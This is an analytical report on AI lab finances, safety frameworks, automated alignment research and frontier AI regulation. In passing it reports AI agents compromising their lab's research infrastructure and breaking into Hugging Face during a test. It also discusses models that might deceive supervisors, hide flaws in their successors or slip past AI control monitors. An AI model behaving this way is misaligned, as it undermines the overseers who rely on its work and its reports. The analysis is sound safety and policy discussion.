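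In its latest full-year accounts, for 2025, OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned, while Anthropic spent $1.03 in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's audited results, with revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The periods differ and both companies are growing fast, so the comparison may already be out of date.

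### When a shift brings in more than it destroys

Better models can make old ones obsolete and still leave a lab much richer. Anthropic's financial results for 2026 are the best evidence for this view.

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 |

In the third quarter of 2025 its revenue had been only $1.4 billion. Without stock-based pay and the donation charge, Anthropic made an operating profit in both of the last two quarters, with margins of 19% and 15%. (Its third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.)

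One argument is that stronger models let a lab sell work that no AI company could sell before. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year from tasks that open-weight models will soon be able to do, and it loses 80% of that revenue. Its next model can do work for which customers now pay $50 billion a year in wages, and the lab charges 30% of that. The lab would earn $15 billion from the new work and $2 billion from the old, so its revenue would rise by 70% to $17 billion despite the loss of most of its original business.

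Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models closely, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. On OpenRouter, market growth made up for most of the share that leading model versions lost.

The third quarter partly tested how capable open-weight models would affect Anthropic's revenue. By then, as Cloutier and colleagues had argued, these models were good enough for much of its coding business, yet its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion. If growth continued at 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

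Chegg's revenue fell long after students had found an alternative, so a lab's revenue could also be slow to show that customers have one. Net revenue retention, like Chegg's retention figures, leaves out customers who never sign up, such as companies that choose an open-weight model from the start. The number of new large customers would be a better signal, as would the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from work an open-weight model can already do. Mozilla estimates that both open-weight and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. If that's right, labs can charge a premium only for longer or more demanding work, and they need customers to keep finding more of that work.

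Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth rate to decline, that it may have to cut token prices, and that it must expand revenue rapidly to pay for its compute. By Mowshowitz's reading, it also expects to lose to rivals if it fails to get AI to build its own successors. A lab that relies on each shift in AI capability to replace the revenue it lost in the previous one has to come out ahead of its rivals every time.

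### How a shortfall could reach safety work

There is little direct evidence of how a revenue shortfall would affect safety budgets, because OpenAI and Anthropic have kept growing. Anthropic's $9.7 billion figure for research compute and infrastructure isn't broken down into safety and other research, so outsiders can't use it to track the company's safety spending.

A lab can fall short on safety funding even when money is plentiful, and the clearest case is OpenAI. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported the following year that the team had never received anything close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Strong demand can squeeze safety work as well as falling revenue can, because when customers want more compute than a lab has, the lab gives up revenue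 by using compute for safety research.

Anthropic's corporate structure gives it some protection from shareholders who might want cuts, but not from compute suppliers demanding payment. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is much of a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

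How a lab would respond to a cash shortage is conjecture. It can't easily cut compute that it has agreed to pay for, so it would probably cut hiring, outside contracts and grants first. It would be unlikely to cut monitoring that business customers insist on or work that the law requires. Research with no immediate use would be easier to postpone. The lab might also release models sooner to bring in revenue, which would leave less time for testing.

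Some safety research could gain from a shortfall. If customers used less compute than a lab had bought, the lab could give the surplus to its researchers at little extra cost. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that, according to the filing, models do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, so spare compute would matter more than it used to. But the lab would have to choose safety research over using the compute to catch up with its rivals, and a lab that was losing customers would be under great pressure to catch up.

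Independent safety groups might not be able to make up for cuts to a lab's safety budget, because some of their donors also have money in the labs. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round and is a major funder of independent AI safety research. Anthropic's employees also hold shares, and the company's matching programme adds to what they give to charity. If a capability shift sharply reduced the value of those shares, funding for safety work could fall inside and outside the lab at the same time.

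## Lab safety plans that assume a lead, a warning or enough time

A capability shift can strand a lab's safety plan even if the lab has plenty of money. Unlike a product, a plan has no sales that would fall when it stops working, so a lab can keep following it long after conditions have changed. Labs have relied on staying ahead of less careful rivals, keeping dangerous models on their own servers, acting when tests reveal a danger, and using AI to do the safety research.

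### Staying at the frontier to influence it

Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable models, although its leaders think such models could cause a catastrophe. They expect other companies to build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. If someone is going to build the most dangerous systems, they would rather it be a company that takes the danger seriously. Some safety research also needs the strongest models, which only frontier labs have, and governments and rivals listen more closely to a company with leading products.

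Whether this lowers the risk depends on how a careful lab affects the others. Suppose a typical lab would cause a disaster 15% of the time if it won the race, and a careful lab 6% of the time. A careful lab with a one-in-three chance of winning lowers the overall risk from 15% to 12%. But it also gives the other labs one more rival, which could make every lab hurry. If that raised both disaster rates by a quarter, the overall risk would be back at 15%.

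The plan therefore assumes that the lab stays near the front, remains more careful than its rivals and doesn't speed them up much. Its effect on rivals' speed is very hard to measure. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. One small company's restraint evidently didn't delay the race much, but Anthropic is no longer small, and rivals now have to keep up with it.

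Anthropic has had some influence on other labs' policies. It published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024. Lax safety practices can spread in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

Some critics think competition has already made Anthropic less careful. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a departing researcher said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

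A much larger group attacked the plan on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

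*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Against the last charge, Anthropic can point out that it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

The signers agree on little else. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to speed it up. Some work for companies with an interest in the outcome. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival lab. But many signers are academics with no obvious commercial stake. Geoffrey Irving also signed. Eight years earlier, he and Dario Amodei, who now runs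 Anthropic, had proposed debate as a safety method.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticizes Anthropic mainly for a gap between its safety branding and its conduct. That criticism could be correct even if Anthropic were the most careful of the frontier labs, so the statement doesn't settle whether the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped.

Anthropic gave its best answer to that question in June, before the statement. It argued that a pause by one lab would change which company led but accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. This is plausible, since several companies are close behind. But the same reasoning would justify continuing at almost any level of danger, as long as some rival was less careful. A better test of the plan is whether Anthropic sometimes accepts disadvantages it could avoid, as it did when it restricted access to Claude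 Mythos Preview.

### Keeping dangerous abilities on the lab's own servers

When a lab hosts a model, customers send requests to the lab's servers and never get a copy of the model's parameters. The lab can check customers' identities, block suspicious requests and close accounts. It can also limit access to people it trusts.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It let selected organisations use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a broad release, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

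The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and was the first to complete it at all. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and at 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one. Mozilla used the model for defense, and released a new version of the Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

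Restricted release assumes that nobody steals the parameters, that trusted users don't misuse the model, and that attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. The last assumption will fail at a fairly predictable time, because open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyberattack skills. A head start that began in April would run out in October or November. Epoch AI reported that in October the open-weight GLM 5.3 was turning Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. This doesn't prove that GLM 5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, because a fix shows an attacker where to look. But if every fix cost the same to exploit, a batch of 271 would cost only about $271,000.

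A six-month head start is useful only if defenders can repair their software in that time. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in Glasswing's first weeks, and that the slow part of cyber defence was now fixing flaws rather than finding them. If maintainers could fix 1,000 a month, for example, 4,000 of the first 10,000 would remain unfixed after six months. Users also have to install the updates, which can take years on equipment that nobody maintains.

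If early access for defenders has an expected useful life of six months, its obsolescence rate is 2 a year, but a lab that keeps its lead can offer it again with each new model. Restricted release may therefore remain useful for a long time, provided defenders clear most of the backlog between models. Funding maintainers could help more with that than adding another layer of identity checks.

Once attackers have an equally capable open-weight model, the restriction stops working and begins to cause harm. A criminal can download the open-weight model, while a hospital's security team that wasn't among the selected organisations may still be waiting for access to the better-supported hosted one. A lab should therefore decide in advance when to widen access.

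Developers of open-weight models can't protect the public by controlling hosted access, so Moonshot tried to keep hacking ability out of the model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

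The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but if failures were independent, an attacker who tried each task twice would still succeed about 96% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge may fail the same way twice. Someone with the model's parameters could also train the missing material back in.

Filtering probably works better when the danger comes from specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from small models' training data. The models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, though they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

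Moonshot can fairly say that it gave up some performance for a protection that, unlike most, stays in place after the model is downloaded, at least until someone retrains it. But its result gives little reason to expect filtered open-weight models to be much less useful to attackers than unfiltered ones.

### Acting when a threshold is crossed

In a safety framework, a lab decides in advance what evidence will make it act. It might start with a danger, such as a model that helps people with little training make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, tests each new model and specifies the protections required if a model reaches it. These usually include filters against misuse and better security against theft. If the protections aren't ready, the lab is supposed to delay the release or stop developing the model.

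Such a plan needs tests that reveal the danger early enough, protections that the lab can finish in time, and managers who are willing to wait. It worked at least once, in May 2025, when Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons of this kind. Anthropic didn't need proof of danger to act, which is important because tests become less useful just as models become harder to assess.

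In its 2023 framework, Anthropic also promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, calls this the only commitment that bound the company. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that no company could meet some of the most demanding requirements alone, such as security against the best-equipped governments. Its new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

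TIME reported that Anthropic still promised a delay under its new policy if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In a close race, they could conclude that the company isn't ahead, and the promise then wouldn't apply even if they thought the danger was severe.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, sees the change as the end of a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used for marketing. Khlaaf also objects that the policy always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harms already happening, such as fraud. Anthropic's best defence is that a promise it would be unlikely to keep could give outsiders false comfort, so revising it openly was better. But a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic removed its promise as that potential loss was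 growing quickly.

### An acceleration noticed too late

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of improvement at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

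Anthropic revised its account of this threshold twice in its share-offering documents:

- On October 26, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
- On November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after it occurred. It also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Rijo reported.
- On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not based this on what it had observed from current models.

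IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, took the November 2 wording to mean that some models had made leaps in ability that nobody noticed at the time. The passage it translates is a narrower admission, about the speed of research and development. The admission is still serious, because a lab can't slow down in response to an acceleration it hasn't noticed.

A lab could take months to notice that progress has sped up. If the length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling every four months and starts doubling every two, then after two months models will handle tasks only 41% longer than they would have on the old trend. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a 12-fold range, so nobody could see a 41% difference in a single measurement. After six months, the tasks will be 2.8 times as long as on the old trend. That difference is easier to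 notice across several models, but by then the change is half a year old. The delay is longer if the lab waits for finished models, because most of the research behind them happened months before.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR read the unredacted version and calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97, according to Zinner. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so a plan that changes sharply at 2 depends on judgement.

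Anthropic's use of forecasts is a sensible response to this problem, because it lets the lab prepare instead of waiting for a clear trend and acting too late. Outsiders can't check the forecasts, though. Anthropic redacted some of them from METR's published assessment, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the public has to take the most important evidence on trust.

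Anthropic doesn't have to pause development when it crosses the threshold. The company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats, including from its own models. It also plans to check systematically whether its models pursue the intended goals, and to produce risk reports with outside review. Some of this could be valuable, particularly a record that people can examine later. But some of the new checks depend on models that may share the faults they are meant to detect.

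### Limits that every lab would have to accept

A lab that pauses alone risks losing its position, which coordination is supposed to prevent by having all the leading labs stop together. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. According to Mowshowitz, the company will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of its proposals for pacing development to apply to the whole industry.

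On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) also reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than give up human control.

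Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and if that probability rises to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity has advantages for an agreement because it is cheap to measure, needs no experts to write long tasks, and still shows small improvements once models score near the maximum on ordinary tests.

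Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's R1-Zero far better at mathematics without rewarding it for predicting ordinary text, so a lab at its perplexity limit could keep making its model more capable this way. More of this training could weaken chain-of-thought monitoring. A dishonest lab could also stay within the limit by training a model to predict ordinary text badly while keeping its other skills.

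Perplexity is hard to compare with human ability too. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which were far below people at most useful work. Whether a model predicts better than a human is therefore a poor guide to when it becomes dangerous. OpenAI could answer that the limits needn't start at the human level, and that labs can combine perplexity with other tests. Kaplan's objections apply mainly to perplexity as the measure and leave the idea of agreed limits intact.

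An agreement would face harder problems than choosing a measure. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Labs would need rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries took decades to build comparable systems for nuclear weapons. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its case for a coordinated pause while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives investors a reason to oppose a pause.

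An agreement to pause between only OpenAI and Anthropic could lose its purpose within months. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly three to four months in general ability, and several of the best open-weight models come from China. If the two American labs stopped today, open-weight models might match their products in about that time, with none of the agreed safeguards. A few months of coordinated delay could still be worthwhile if the labs used it to finish something specific, such as running a set of tests or fixing known flaws.

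### Having AI do the alignment research

OpenAI made automated research the centre of its safety strategy in 2023. It promised a fifth of its compute to a team that planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run many copies of it. People would need to check only that first system thoroughly. It would help align a stronger successor, which would help align the next one.

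The idea is attractive because it turns faster AI progress from a threat into a source of help. A lab can't hire 10,000 experienced alignment researchers, because far fewer than that exist, but it might be able to run 10,000 copies of a model. AI agents can also try ideas that a person would never find time for.

The evidence that AI can do research tasks is strong. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October. The company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so people there evidently find it useful. But if an agent returns 100 pieces of work and 46 are right, someone has to identify the other 54. Checking a program that either runs or fails is quick, but an expert can take days to check an argument that a new training method makes models honest.

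AI models also seem weak at choosing what to study. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A second Claude judged the answers, so the scores may be too high. On this evidence, AI can usefully advise researchers who have taken a wrong turn, but it would be a poor replacement for those who are choosing well.

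AI may therefore speed up alignment research less than the research that makes models more capable. Amdahl's law describes the problem. If AI does a share a of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is

1/((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose AI makes 90% of capability research ten times faster, but only 50% of alignment research, because the other half is hard to score. Overall, capability research would then go 5.3 times faster and alignment research 1.8 times faster. Three years of capability work would take about seven months and three years of alignment work about 20 months, so safety would fall further behind even though automation had sped up both fields.

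Optimists can reply that the shares may be closer than that. Much alignment research is ordinary engineering, such as building tests, training probes and running experiments. Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong training, in which Claude agents far outperformed two people, is an encouraging example despite its limits. A lab could also give alignment research more compute, which would shift the balance toward alignment even if AI were equally good at alignment and capabilities research. But it is doubtful that labs would do that while racing each other, given that OpenAI failed to deliver the compute it promised in 2023.

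The more fundamental objection is that a model strong enough to solve the hard alignment problems may also be able to deceive its supervisors. If it has the wrong goals, it could hide a flaw in its successor or steer researchers away from a method that would expose it. The lab would then have to solve much of the alignment problem before it could rely on the model to solve it. OpenAI had a warning of this in July, when it discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

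Anthropic warns that as models build their successors, the rare misalignment in today's models could compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals, the chance of ten in a row doing so would be only 60%. Checks that caught and fixed half of the failures would raise that to 78%. These figures assume the risk stays constant, but it could fall if each generation made the next one easier to check, or rise if the models learned to pass the checks.

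Labs may not need fully trustworthy AI helpers if they can catch bad work. Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research developed this approach, known as AI control, in 2023. They had a strong model that they didn't trust write code, used a weaker trusted model to look for hidden sabotage, and saved limited human checking for the most suspicious cases. The strong model could then do useful work even if it was trying to cause harm. This is the best answer to the trust objection, and it suits work in which sabotage leaves something to find, such as a hidden flaw in a program. It suits research less well, because a model could do damage by neglecting a promising idea, which would leave no bad code to flag.

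Anthropic has accepted part of the objection. According to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026), it told investors that it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. It is considering policy changes to keep people in control of the process. Those changes would make the plan safer but slower, since people would still have to understand work that AI produces much faster than they can read it. Anthropic has already found that human code review is slowing its engineers down.

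Labs may have little time to learn how far they can trust today's AI helpers, because they would need to do so while the helpers are still weak enough for people to catch most of their mistakes. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months from now. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 13-fold by then.

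## Demand for safety work created by law and insurance

A law can give safety firms steadier demand than a lab's policy does, because a lab can't drop a legal duty the way Anthropic could drop its voluntary commitment to pause. A lab that is legally required to have a yearly audit has to pay for one, even if the auditor's methods are no longer the best available.

In the earlier example, a tool that cost $10 million lost its owner $4.5 million if its expected life was one year. Suppose half of its $6 million yearly margin comes from reports that customers need by law, and legislators repeal or rewrite the requirement at a rate of 0.2 a year. The legally required half is worth $10 million by itself, and the owner gains $2.7 million overall. If customers won't need the reports until Illinois starts requiring audits in 13 months, the tool only breaks even.

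In this example, the tool's owner could still earn the half of its margin that comes from legal requirements even if the tool stopped protecting anyone.

### What the four laws require

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains one and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

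| Law | Start | Main duties | Services it creates demand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days | Risk assessment, incident response, security for model parameters |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report and a registration | The same, with faster investigation of incidents |
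| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Independent auditing |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluate and attack-test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Capability evaluations, red-teaming, security |

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) leaves most safety work to the labs. Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

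The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers less time to report an incident, but the 72-hour deadline starts only once they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened. A lab with poor monitoring will therefore have less to report, so the deadline creates less demand for monitoring than it seems to.

The state laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test and hurt nobody, so a similar break-in might not count.

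Illinois creates the clearest new market for safety work. SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires a yearly audit of labs. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors need experience with experts in frontier model safety, and they get access to unredacted documents. The lab can't make the auditors' pay depend on the result, and it has to publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days.

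Neither an auditor nor the lab it audits may have a financial interest in the other. Promptfoo therefore couldn't audit OpenAI once OpenAI owned it, and Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic while Anthropic held its shares. A safety firm that accepts investment from a lab may lose the chance to sell audits to that lab later.

The auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a lab with a weak framework could pass. Checking compliance is easier than judging whether a model is safe, and it will probably suit both specialist testers and accounting and law firms with a few technical staff.

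The market for these audits will be small. If ten companies qualify and each pays $2 million a year, auditors will earn $20 million, less than 1% of what Gartner expects organisations to spend on securing AI in 2026. Auditors will also depend on a few customers, as Appen and Mercor did. The penalties are too small to make a lab buy a thorough audit. The text the Illinois Senate passed caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

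EU rules create more varied work. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists model evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports and protection against theft. Labs can do much of this themselves, but many will need outside testers. Every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model poses systemic risk, also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, which is mostly work for lawyers.

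California has begun to regulate auditors before requiring frontier labs to use them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills in September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other requires a state registry by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors can't do the audits needed to comply with state law. Registration could become valuable to auditors and remain so as models improve, but it could also keep out newcomers with better methods.

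### How a capable model falls below the thresholds

Legislators set a threshold for training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts and more of it has usually meant a more capable model. They added a revenue threshold to spare small companies the cost of compliance. Both thresholds rest on the assumption that dangerous models will come from large companies that spend heavily on training.

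DeepSeek's R1 shows how that assumption can fail. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and it trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the threshold in the states' laws. Even if turning the model into R1 had doubled the total, the total would have stayed below both thresholds. Yet R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available.

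Using more computation when a model is run can add ability that none of these thresholds include. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained from the same base model, scored 71.0% in the school mathematics competition. Its score rose to 86.7%, without any more training, when DeepSeek had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer.

R1 is far behind today's best models, but as training gets more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below the rules' thresholds. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year, twice the states' threshold, would take only about 7 × 10²⁵ next year. The law would cover the first developer to build such a model but not those that matched its ability a year later.

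The revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because a startup could raise $2 billion and train a model well above 10²⁶ operations while having no revenue. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. Because the laws use the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028 wouldn't count as large until 2029.

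Companies that modify other developers' models may also fall outside SB 53, which seems to cover only a developer that itself uses enough computation to pass the threshold. If so, someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its safeguards using little computation would have no duties under the law.

### Updating the thresholds

SB 53 includes a finding that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the department can't make those changes itself. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. Illinois's emergency management agency will also recommend updates, beginning in 2029.

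New York has more flexibility. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. The regulator can add reporting requirements, though the Act doesn't expressly let it change the thresholds.

The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A model like R1 could therefore come under the EU's stricter rules if the Commission acted in time. Progress on the threshold itself has been slow:

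- In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published six studies, some of them on compute thresholds and on how to categorise models, as MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported.
- In February 2026 an internal note put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).
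- In April Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Developers were expected to release tens of models above the threshold within months.

The EU threshold can therefore cover many models that are no longer exceptional while missing efficient ones that are. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exclude the unexceptional models but miss more of the efficient, exceptional ones. It would also hurt firms that test models for mid-sized developers, since many of their customers would no longer need the tests. A rule change could thus affect these firms in much the same way as a capability shift.

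OpenAI wants Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, Xinhua reported. Rules based on what a model can do would cover models like R1 and exempt large but harmless ones. But they would depend on capability evaluations, which become less useful as models improve. If estimates vary as widely as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol, a regulator might not be able to tell whether a model had crossed a legal threshold.

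A California bill introduced in December would cover the five fastest-moving labs instead of setting a fixed threshold. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the bill would cap the share of computing power these labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, and that the state would adjust the caps every quarter. Independent verifiers would check the labs' monthly safety reports, which would create far more work than a yearly audit. A relative threshold keeps up with progress, but it would leave out a sixth lab that was only slightly behind.

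### Insuring AI agents

Insurance can create demand for safety work without a new law. A bank might refuse to buy an AI agent from an uninsured seller, and an insurer might refuse to cover a seller whose agent fails its tests.

An insurer normally sets a price by multiplying how often it expects claims by their average cost, then adding expenses and profit. If one customer in 50 makes a claim each year and the average claim is $2 million, the expected loss is $40,000 per policy. If expenses and profit take up 35% of the premium, the insurer charges about $61,500.

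Insurers usually estimate these figures from years of past claims, but AI agents may change too quickly for that. If an insurer covers 100 similar agents for six months without a claim, the true claim rate could still be almost 6% a year, three times the rate it assumed. To be fairly sure that the rate is below 0.3%, the insurer would need about 1,000 policy-years without a claim, or ten years with 100 customers. By then, the agents and their attackers would be using very different models.

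If a new model tripled the rate of successful attacks, the expected loss would rise to $120,000 and the insurer would lose money on the average policy. It could raise its price at the next renewal, usually within a year, so it could adapt faster than most legislatures.

Losses that hit many customers at once are harder to handle. With 1,000 such policies, the insurer collects about $61.5 million and expects 20 claims totaling $40 million. But if all the agents use the same model, one flaw could lead to 1,000 claims totaling $2 billion.

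Some insurers exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. A company's ordinary insurance may therefore no longer cover its AI agents.

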